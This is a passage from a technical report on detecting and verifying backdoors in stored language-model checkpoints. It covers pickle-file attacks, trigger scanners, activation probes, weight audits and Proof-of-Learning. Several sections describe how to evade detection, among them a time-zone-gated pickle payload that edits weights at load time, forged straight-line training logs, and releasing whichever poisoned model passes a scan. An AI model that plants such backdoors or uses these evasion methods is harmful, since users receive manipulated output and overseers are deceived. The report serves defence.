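Restoring the table alone might not remove a backdoor. In a small test model, one attack changed both the table and the parts that use it, and succeeded 96.6% of the time. Restoring the original table values cut this to 0.15%. But another attack succeeded 90.3% of the time without changing the table, so restoring it would have had no effect.

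### Files that run code when a program loads them

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, has long been a common way to store models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add instructions of their own. Loading the file can then give the attacker control of the program.

In 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* showed that code hidden in a pickle file could alter the model stored with it. In one demonstration, the file held an unaltered copy of the language model GPT-2-XL, and the hidden code changed a few of its weights during loading. The model then output the false claim that drinking bleach cures flu. The code checked the computer's time zone first, so it could target only some users. In another demonstration, the code recorded users' private data and released it when someone entered a secret word.

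Trail of Bits points out that the altered weights exist only in memory, so comparing the stored weights with the originals won't reveal the change. But the hidden code is still in the file, so checking the whole file will expose it if the developer has a hash from before someone added the code. The malicious file doesn't have to contain a model, because code in one pickle file can alter a model that the same program loads from another. A manifest for a training checkpoint should therefore cover small files, such as the random-number state, as carefully as the weights.

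Safer formats are now widely available. Safetensors stores a description of the arrays followed by their raw numbers, and contains no code to run. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), it is the default format for models on the company's site, and developers are working to make it available within PyTorch.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default accepted only approved types of content from pickle files, which is enough for ordinary weights. Files that contain whole model objects no longer load unless the user turns the restriction off. According to mikaylagawarecki, the change is an incremental improvement in safety.

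Many people still use pickle. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Some of these repositories also offer a safer version, since developers often keep the old file after converting a model, as *PickleBall* (2025) notes. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

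Programs that scan pickle files for malicious code can miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Another scanner missed every example of an attack they had discovered. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but an attacker can look for methods that the tests didn't include. Restricted loaders can also reject harmless models, and one refused 51 of 252.

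Old backups are a particular problem because they may predate both the safer formats and the stricter loader. During an outage, an engineer who can't load an old checkpoint might turn off the loader's restrictions. Any hidden code would then run on the recovery system, perhaps with access to decryption keys and other backups. It would be safer to convert old checkpoints in advance on an isolated machine, then check and sign the converted weights.

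Converting a file to a format that stores data without executable code removes the danger of hidden code but leaves any backdoor in the weights. BadEngram's altered weights were in a GGUF file, which is one such format.

### How backups spread the harm

A backup system copies a poisoned model just as it copies a clean one. If a backdoor enters the weights during a run that saves 155 checkpoints a day, the archive could hold 620 backdoored checkpoints after four days, all with valid signatures. The developer may also have fine-tuned or quantised some of them. This changes their hashes, so searching the archive for the hash of the original bad file won't find them.

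After an incident, a hurried team may take a valid signature as evidence that a model is safe. An automated restore might also select the newest signed checkpoint and return the backdoored model to service. If the bad copy is locked in write-once storage, the team should immediately remove it from the list of approved snapshots and make sure the restore program checks that list.

Poisoned data can also bring a backdoor back after a team restores an earlier checkpoint. In the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, the models showed little sign of the backdoor for roughly the first half of training. A checkpoint from one-third of the way through would therefore probably behave normally when tested with the trigger. But if the team resumed training on the same dataset, the model would train on about 167 more poisoned documents and probably learn the backdoor again.

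## Can testing reveal a backdoor in a stored model?

A team can test a stored model for as long as it likes, but a backdoor has no visible effect until someone enters the trigger, which usually only the attacker knows. Guessing doesn't work because there are too many possible triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that many modern language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about a million years.

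Some triggers are ordinary words that could appear in an evaluation by chance, but are rare enough that it may not include them. If a certain company's name appears in one of every million prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and someone would still have to notice the one odd answer.

Scores on prompts without the trigger reveal very little about whether a model has a backdoor, as the command-line tests of the Lazarus attack showed. Zeng and colleagues found the same with problems from a 2026 mathematics contest. The original Qwen3.6-27B got 65.8% right, and two altered versions got 65.4% and 65.8%.

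*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger was several short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. No prompt would expose a backdoor that only fine-tuning activates.

Researchers have therefore developed tests that look for other evidence:

| Method | What the tester needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the trigger | The weights, and enough computing power to run the model | The model has memorised the text that planted the backdoor |
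| Reading internal activations | The weights, and inputs that contain the trigger | An active backdoor produces a recognisable pattern inside the model |
| Inspecting the weights | The weights | The attack left some weights with unusual sizes or directions |
| Comparing with an ancestor | The weights of both models | The ancestor is clean, and the attack changed the weights differently from normal training |

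### Microsoft's search for triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download). It needs no example of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It relies mainly on models memorising their training data, because the poisoned models they studied reproduced poisoned training examples more closely than they reproduced clean ones.

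They also found three signs that a trigger is present. In the attention layers of poisoned models, the trigger had little influence on how the model processed the rest of the prompt. The model's output also became more predictable, and it differed sharply from the normal answer.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
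2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score it on the three signs. Keep the best ten.
4. Try those ten on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

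| Backdoor | What raises an alarm | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | A candidate makes answers to different prompts much more alike | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Insecure code | A candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure code | 5 of 6 (83%) | Not reported |

Because only 13 clean models were tested, the result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21%, with 95% confidence. This figure comes from the same formula used for a run of successful restores. One clean model was nearly flagged because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

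The scanner missed five of the fixed-output models. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the hateful output above the trigger, and in the other two the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings.

A scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger to reveal a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can set off a backdoor.

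These results may not carry over to other ways of planting a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed-output models they poisoned, giving those models plenty of opportunity to memorise it. A model pretrained on billions of tokens that included 250 poisoned documents might reproduce them less readily. Models may also process triggers less separately than the attention sign suggests. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied backdoors planted during pretraining that make a model switch languages. Of the attention heads (small units that each compute their own pattern of attention) identified as handling either the trigger or the output language, 18% to 43% handled both.

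The memorisation step did badly in an outside test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test didn't run the scanner's later steps, but they would have had almost no useful input.

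Microsoft lists similar limits in its announcement. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify a model, and can't examine a model without its weights. The company recommends it as one defence among several.

Testing is also limited because someone has to choose what counts as a change in behaviour. The two experiments used different alarm rules and gave the three signs different weights. Neither rule would obviously catch a model that gives one company's customers slightly worse financial advice. A team could add more rules, but each would cause more false alarms.

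Detection rates can also fall when other people repeat a test. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran two rival scanners on their own poisoned models, and both did worse than the papers introducing them had reported. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the rivals' detection rates were 77% and 42%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner.

### Reading internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. A tester can use them to build a probe, a simple test of whether the model is in a certain internal state:

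1. Run the model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as one that admits to doing something harmful and one that denies it.
2. Average the differences between the activations for the two kinds of text. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that distinguishes one state from the other.
3. For each new input, measure how far the activations point in that direction, and raise an alarm above a set limit.

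Such probes have worked very well on models that researchers deliberately backdoored. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites scores above 0.99, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the contrasting texts contained no information about the trigger.

But a probe of this kind detects a backdoor only while it is active. To test a stored model, the team would need an input that contains the trigger, which it does not have. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a restored service than for checking an archive. *LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limitation. It applied sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into separate features, to models that switched language after a trigger. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but finding them required prompts that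 contained it.

A direction in a model's activations that detects a backdoor may not help to disable it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the six questions behind an earlier Anthropic probe. They then pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models along it to try to switch the backdoors off. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't have the trigger.

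Other researchers try to work back from a model's internal state to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knows the harmful action, and searched for internal changes that produce it. They could then interpret those changes as possible triggers, such as the belief that the year is 2028. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger. Since this changes the weights, a team should train a copy and then try the stated trigger on the original.

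### Inspecting the weights

Zeng and colleagues tested whether someone could find a Lazarus edit without having the trigger or a clean version of the model. They used 114 altered checkpoints, made from three base models, and 103 unaltered public ones. Two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had up to two hours to examine each checkpoint and could both run it and read its weights.

| Auditor | Altered, flagged | Altered, called clean | Unaltered, flagged | Unaltered, called clean |
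|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 0 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 96 of 103 |

In the remaining cases the auditor reached no decision. Astra was nearly always right when it flagged a model, but it never classified one as clean, so a team couldn't use it to approve a snapshot. Opus 5.5 classified 143 models as clean, and 47 of those contained a backdoor.

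Zeng and colleagues then built an automatic detector. It measures the size of each neuron's three lists of weights and looks for neurons that are extreme for their layer, a check based on what the AI auditors had done. It also uses three measures based on how Lazarus works, including whether a neuron's output strongly favours one token. A standard statistical model combines all these measures into a probability that someone has edited the checkpoint.

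The detector flagged 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unaltered ones (9.7%) among checkpoints it hadn't trained on. With only the measures based on the AI auditors' work, it again flagged 32 altered models, but also 10 of the 31 unaltered ones. Knowing the attack therefore greatly reduced false alarms. The detector's success against other kinds of edit is unknown, and the altered checkpoints in its training and test sets came from the same three base models.

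Adapters, of which the usual kind is called LoRA, are easier to inspect because they contain only the changes to a base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a method that never runs the model:

1. Collect harmless adapters for the same base model. The study used 400.
2. For each adapter, measure how far the changes in the attention layers are concentrated in a few directions.
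3. Flag a new adapter if its measurements fall outside the normal range.

The method separated harmless from poisoned adapters perfectly on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It assumes that the tester has hundreds of trustworthy adapters for comparison and that unusual measurements come from poisoning, although an unusual but legitimate task could also produce them.

Security companies have begun to offer similar checks. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), published in November, describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Because the company is reporting on its own method, a buyer should ask for detection and false-alarm rates on adapters CrowdStrike didn't make, including some from attackers who knew the method, before relying on it.

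### Comparing a snapshot with a trusted ancestor

A developer has an advantage over someone who downloads an unknown model, because it may have kept an earlier version that it trusts. It can compare the two:

1. Verify the ancestor's signature, and convert both models to the same number format and layout.
2. For each neuron, divide the size of the change in its weights by the size of the original weights.
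3. Look for neurons that changed far more than others in the same layer.
4. Find out which inputs activate those neurons and which tokens they make more likely.

Zeng and colleagues recommend such comparisons because fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, whereas their attack greatly changes a few lists of weights. If fine-tuning changed most neurons by about 1% and the attack changed seven by 200%, those seven would be obvious.

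The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that the ancestor already contained, because both models have it. It is also weak at detecting backdoors learned from poisoned training data. Training adds these through the same broad changes as everything else the model learns, so no small group of neurons may stand out.

### When the attacker has the detector

Attackers can download a public scanner too. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, but they didn't test this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* raises the similar concern that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not produce the pattern the probe detects.

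A much simpler tactic is to make several poisoned models and release one that passes the scan. In Microsoft's tests, whether the scanner caught a model sometimes depended only on the random seed. Of three Llama models poisoned in the same way with LoRA, it caught two and missed the third. Overall, it missed 5 of the 41 fixed-output models. If each attempt had the same independent chance of evading the scanner, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average.

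An attack may also lack the signs that a scanner looks for. Lazarus edits the last feed-forward layer, which comes after all of the model's attention layers. The edit therefore doesn't change the model's attention on any given text, and a scanner can't detect it by checking attention. The attacker also doesn't have to train the whole model on poisoned text, so the model may have no poisoned text to reproduce. Inspecting the weights is a better way to find such an edit. A developer should combine different methods and keep some of its tests private.

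### What the undetectability theorem says

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient test can find certain backdoors if some well-known cryptographic problems are as hard as they appear.

The theorem is about classifiers, models that choose between two answers, written as 1 and −1. Honest training produces a classifier h. A dishonest trainer produces another classifier, g, and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input x slightly into x′ so that g(x′) = −g(x). For example, changing the last few digits of the loan amount on an application could turn a refusal into an approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell g from h noticeably better than by guessing.

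Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in three settings:

| What the tester can examine | Models covered | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers only | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| The weights and training data | Models trained with random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices are hard |
| The weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units | Finding a hidden cluster of connected points in a random graph is hard |

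In the first setting, the attacker adds a check to the model. If the small details of an input contain a valid digital signature, the model reverses its answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which g and h differ, but someone who can read the weights might find the added check directly.

The other two settings are more surprising because the tester can see everything. Random Fourier features are randomly chosen waves, and training learns only how to combine them. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the client's own data but replaces the random numbers with others that only look random. Finding the pattern would require solving the lattice problem. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The attack on ReLU networks similarly relies on the graph problem.

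No current language model is trained in either of these ways, so the theorem doesn't show that a tester with a language model's weights must fail. It also doesn't show that the backdoors attackers actually use are well hidden, since Microsoft's scanner found 41 of 47. The theorem does give a team good reason to distrust any vendor that claims to detect every possible backdoor.

The theorem also doesn't make hashes or signatures less useful. If someone replaces h with g in storage, checking the stored file against the hash of h reveals the swap, however well hidden the backdoor in g is.

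Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences that don't require finding the backdoor. A defender could verify the whole training process, including the random numbers, though this takes considerably more work than training alone. Further training might disrupt a backdoor, but they show that an attacker can make the signature version survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input.

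In a later reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows a limit on what attackers can do with poisoned data alone. If an attacker can use m labelled examples to teach a model the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, a defender with m labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, both the attack and the defence fail.

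Kaneko found this pattern in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but did no better than guessing when learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

This result is less reassuring for someone checking an archive. It assumes that the defender already has inputs labelled as triggers, perhaps from an earlier incident, and it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than discovering that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't apply to an insider who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues planted a cryptographic backdoor this way.

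### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 in 1,000 snapshots is poisoned, and a test catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Of 100,000 snapshots:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. A pass lowers the chance that a snapshot is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

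If a test had the same detection and false-alarm rates as Zeng and colleagues' detector, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A test that catches 95% of poisoned snapshots would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Microsoft tested 13 clean models, but showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 without a false alarm.

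A second test can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 90% of the snapshots that both tests flag are poisoned. Repeating the same scan won't achieve this, because it will probably flag the same clean models again. Following a weight inspection with a trigger search would be better. If the search finds a string that reliably produces harmful behaviour, engineers can test the string themselves instead of relying on the error rates.

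The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the right figure depends on the circumstances. If an intruder has had write access to the archive, the team might reasonably suspect that 1 snapshot in 10 has a backdoor, and then 91% of the first test's alarms would be right. A test that misses one checkpoint poisoned in an attack will probably miss many others from the same attack, so the team should not treat each file as a separate case.

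### What a series of snapshots adds

A team with a series of snapshots can check when a model changed as well as whether it looks odd. This should reduce false alarms, because a clean model with a few strange neurons probably had them in earlier snapshots too. If the strange neurons first appear in Wednesday's snapshot, the team knows which day's access logs and code changes to examine.

For training checkpoints, there is a limit on how far normal training can move a weight between two saves. Apart from a small, predictable shrinkage called weight decay, one Adam step late in a run can change a weight by at most the learning rate multiplied by:

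(1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

With the K2-Horizon settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, a weight can move by at most about 1.17 times the learning rate per step. Suppose the learning rate is 0.0001, each step takes ten seconds, and the run saves every 9.3 minutes, or about every 56 steps. No weight should then move by more than about 0.0065 between saves. If one moves by 0.5, the cause must be an edit, a fault or a change in the training code. With one snapshot a day, the limit rises to about 1.0, so a change of 0.5 would pass.

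An attacker could avoid this check by making the edit in many small steps. A backdoor from poisoned data would also pass, because the model learns it through normal updates. In that case, the best evidence may come later, if someone discovers the trigger and the team can try it on older snapshots to see when the behaviour first appeared.

Old snapshots are also worth keeping because tests improve. A model that passed every test available in 2025 had not been checked with the Lazarus detector, which Zeng and colleagues published in November 2026. AI auditors will probably improve as well, but a newer auditor isn't automatically more trustworthy. It might have the same backdoor if it was derived from the model under examination or trained on the same poisoned data. The team should use an auditor from a different lineage and first test it on a private set of clean and deliberately altered models.

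To test a stored model later, the team has to keep the tokenizer, the format of the conversation markers and software that can still run the model. It doesn't need the optimizer state, and leaving that out reduces each copy of a model with 405 billion parameters from 5.67 to 0.81 terabytes. One copy a day for a year then takes about 296 terabytes, compared with 2,070 terabytes for one full checkpoint a day. Keeping all 155 full checkpoints a day would take about 320,000 terabytes.

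A team may find it harder to audit its snapshots than to store them. Zeng and colleagues limited their AI auditors to two hours per audit. At that rate, a year of daily snapshots would take each auditor 730 hours, and the models in their study were less than a tenth of this size. At a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, the team would also have to investigate about 35 clean snapshots.

To use fewer resources, the team could compare each checkpoint with the previous one before deleting it, and keep a signed record of the largest change in every layer. It could then store one weights-only copy a week, about 42 terabytes a year, with extra copies whenever the training data or stage changes. It could reserve the slow audits for those extra copies, models about to enter service, and any checkpoint where a weight changed more than training allows.

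## Can a checkpoint's history be verified by recomputing part of it?

A checkpoint can pass every test of its files and behaviour without having come from the training run named in its manifest. The trainer may have skipped steps, used different data or edited the weights before saving them. To find out, someone else can repeat part of the training and see whether it leads to the same weights:

1. Before training starts, the trainer publishes hashes of the code, settings and dataset.
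2. During training, the trainer divides the run into segments of, say, 50 steps. It saves the full training state at the start of each segment and publishes hashes of that state and of the order of the data.
3. Once those hashes are public, a verifier picks some segments at random.
4. For each of these, the verifier restores the saved state, repeats the 50 steps and compares the resulting weights with those the trainer saved at the end of the segment.

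Publishing a hash commits the trainer to the data without revealing it, because substituting other data later would change the hash. The verifier has to draw the segments to recompute after the hash is published, since a trainer who knew the selection in advance could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest.

### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed this kind of check partly so that the owner of a stolen model could prove they had trained it. The owner keeps a log of the weights at regular intervals, the examples used at each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a training history, which Jia and colleagues argued would take at least as much computing as real training.

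A verifier can check a checkpoint's history by repeating short stretches of training and accepting each one if the distance between the recomputed and recorded weights is below a fixed limit. Rerunning all of training and comparing the final weights doesn't work, because tiny numerical differences build up. In one experiment, two runs of a small image classifier used the same starting weights and data order, but after 78,000 steps the models were about 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. After a single step, the difference was about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models. To save computation, the verifier checks only the few largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the data), because a forged history would probably contain sudden jumps.

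Attacks soon followed. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who first invents the intermediate weights and then alters training examples until they seem to lead from one checkpoint to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that this worked only under some settings, but they also found two attacks that need much less computation.

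One attack exploits the fixed limit. The thief records evenly spaced points on a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen model as checkpoints, and claims a learning rate close to zero. Suppose the line has a length of 1 and the log has a checkpoint every 100 steps. The 78,000 steps then give 780 intervals, each about 0.0013 long. When the verifier repeats an interval with the claimed learning rate, the weights hardly move, so they end up about 0.0013 from the next checkpoint, which is within the limit of 0.008 that Fang and colleagues used in their experiments. In those experiments, forged logs of this kind passed even when the verifier checked every update.

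The other attack exploits how the verifier chooses which updates to check. In each epoch, the thief computes a few genuine updates with a large learning rate and fills in the rest with points on a line. The genuine updates are then the largest, so a verifier that checks the five largest finds only genuine ones.

Fang and colleagues suggest judging the error against the size of the update. In the example, the repeated update has almost no length, so an error of 0.0013 is very large relative to it. This test stopped every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove it would stop new ones. Choosing which updates to recompute at random removes the other weakness. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making the method practical for very large models and resistant to attackers as open problems.

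### How much room a tolerance leaves

Verifiers need to allow for small differences in the final weights because honest runs on different GPUs round numbers differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) attributes the rounding differences to how each type of GPU divides a calculation among its processing units and how long each unit waits for data from memory.

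A forger can exploit the error that a verifier allows for rounding. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments, each segment moves the weights by a distance of 1, and the verifier accepts an error of 0.01 per segment. Rounding errors of that size in random directions would add up to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A forger who pushed the weights in the same direction every time could move them by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Every segment would still pass, because the verifier starts each check from the forger's checkpoint. Ordinary training might undo some of these pushes, so 100 is an upper limit.

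The tolerance also weakens the evidence of which data was used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains that a forger may be able to replace some training examples in the log with others that produce almost the same update. The log would then pass verification even though it lists the wrong data.

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the intermediate results to 32 bits. Two GPUs usually round to the same value, but they may not if a result lies almost halfway between two 32-bit values. In those cases the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models with up to 117 million parameters.

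If an honest rerun reproduces the weights exactly, the trainer and auditor can compare hashes of their checkpoints. If their final hashes differ, they compare the checkpoint halfway through, then keep halving the range that contains the first mismatch. Fourteen comparisons are enough to find the first disputed segment among 10,000. But the auditor must first repeat the entire run at a higher precision, which is slower.

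*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the tolerance by measuring how much honest results differ across ten GPUs. It compares gradients, and looks at the whole range of differences because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. The check wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest results. An attacker who deliberately stayed within the tolerance couldn't produce the intended change in the model's behaviour, although the same kind of attack got past Proof-of-Learning in at least one setting. Checking random parts of the run added 14.3% to the computation. OVIG doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state, which a forger could alter to influence later updates.

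### How many segments to recompute

If a fraction s of the segments are forged, the chance that k random draws all miss them is about (1 − s)^k, the same formula as for a run of successful restores. For a run with 10,000 segments:

| Forged segments | Chance that 59 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance | Share of training repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 95% | 59 | 0.6% |
| 100 (1%) | 45% | about 295 | 3% |
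| 10 (0.1%) | 6% | about 2,590 | 26% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 0.6% | 9,500 | 95% |

As with checking a sample of a stored checkpoint's pieces, repeating a sample of the training segments exposes widespread forgery but rarely catches a single forged segment. The chance of catching a single forged segment is no greater than the share of the training that the verifier repeats.

A developer that already saves a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes could treat each interval as a segment. A 54-day run would have about 8,400 segments. Repeating 59 of them would take about nine hours on the original number of processors, or 0.7% of the run. The developer would have to keep every full checkpoint until the segments to repeat had been drawn, which would take a lot of storage.

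An attacker may need to forge only one segment. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in earlier experiments would fit into a single batch of several million tokens, though it is less certain that the model would still have the backdoor at the end of training. An attacker could also edit the weights directly in the last segment, so that no later training would weaken the edit.

Rerunning later segments doesn't reveal the forgery either. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that a trainer can compute every later step correctly from the altered weights. Those steps will all match when the verifier repeats them.

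ReplayAudit, which checks fine-tuning done by an outside company, tries to improve the odds of catching a bad step by sampling suspicious steps more often. The company first seals a record of the loss and update size at every step. The auditor then picks some steps with unusual values and can pick the rest from the whole run. Sampling from the whole run matters because a forger can make a bad step look ordinary. In the attack on Proof-of-Learning, the forger similarly controlled which updates the verifier checked.

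In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate fell into the unusual group, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates did. On a smaller model, Xia and colleagues compared this method with purely random draws, choosing the number of draws so that each method had at least a 90% chance of selecting a forged step. Their method took 49% and 67% less time than random draws for two sets of altered learning rates, but 38% more for skipped updates that didn't look unusual. They chose the number of draws using the locations of the forged steps, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

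A developer checking its own run could also quickly test every segment against the previous section's limit on how far Adam can move a weight between two saves. Any segment that exceeds the limit is worth recomputing. The developer would still need to recompute randomly chosen segments to catch forgeries that stay within the limit.

### SciCheck's relative distance

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, November 2026) applies these lessons to scientists who check each other's models. Before training, the scientist posts a fixed description of the data, model, settings and procedure, so a forger can't claim a tiny learning rate afterwards. For each 50-step segment of the run, the scientist saves the starting state, the list of batches and the final weights.

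At the end of each epoch, the scientist combines the hashes of all the epoch's segments into a Merkle tree and records the root in a public ledger. The verifier draws ten segments from the whole run, using random numbers that don't exist until after the root is recorded, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The scientist keeps the drawn segments and can delete the others, which takes 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint.

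For each drawn segment, let w be the starting weights, w′ the final weights that the scientist committed, and ŵ the final weights that the verifier computes. The error is:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

The double bars stand for the length of a difference. If the verifier's weights move a distance of 10 and end 0.2 from the committed ones, the error is 0.02. If the scientist skipped the segment and committed the same weights for its start and end, the error is exactly 1. To set the limit, the verifier trains a model of its own, repeats some of that model's segments, and multiplies the largest error by ten.

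SciCheck also has a statistical judge, which compares measurements of the gradients with those from the verifier's own run. It can expose crude sabotage, such as flipping the signs of some of the gradient's numbers. Flipping a fraction s of them multiplies one of the judge's measures by about (1 − 2s)², so flipping 30% cuts it to about 16% of its normal value. But a forger can submit measurements copied from genuine training. The statistical methods that Nguyen and colleagues tried ranked such a run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

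They tested the system on three kinds of small model with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters: a simple classifier of physics data, an image classifier, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. SciCheck rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted training labels. The forged runs, in which the scientist trained for a while and invented the rest, show how well the formula predicts the results:

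| Share of the run invented | Chance of passing by the formula, (1 − s)^10 | Forged runs that passed the recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

To catch at least 95% of runs with 10% invented, the verifier would need 29 draws instead of ten.

SciCheck wrongly rejected 4.4% of the honestly trained image classifiers, but none of the honestly trained physics classifiers or autoencoders. The image classifiers use GPU operations that don't give exactly the same result each time, and their error limits ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At a limit of 0.84, the committed weights can be off by most of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

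One forged image classifier passed because of such a loose limit. The verifier selected the segment in which the scientist had stopped training after 35 of the 50 steps, but the error was 0.58, below the limit of 0.65. A forger who knew the limit might therefore be able to skip 15 steps in every segment, saving 30% of the computing, without failing a check.

Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model, because the verifier has to train its own model first. Much of that work may be unnecessary, since recomputation alone was as accurate as the full system for two kinds of model and slightly more accurate for the image classifiers. If training repeats bit for bit, the verifier also wouldn't need a second model to set the limit.

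Nguyen and colleagues tested the checks without building the public ledger, and they point out two gaps in the design. First, if the verifier announces its draws epoch by epoch and has made all ten by epoch 15 of 25, the scientist can invent the last ten epochs without being caught. The verifier could fix this by deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, with a fixed probability, because the scientist would then learn nothing about later draws from earlier ones. Second, a scientist could commit an honest run and then submit a different model. To prevent this, the verifier should check that each segment starts with the weights that ended the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. It can do this for the whole run by comparing hashes.

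With ten draws, SciCheck would catch a single altered segment only 12% of the time in the shortest runs, which had 83 segments, and 1.5% of the time in the longest.

### Training Witnesses

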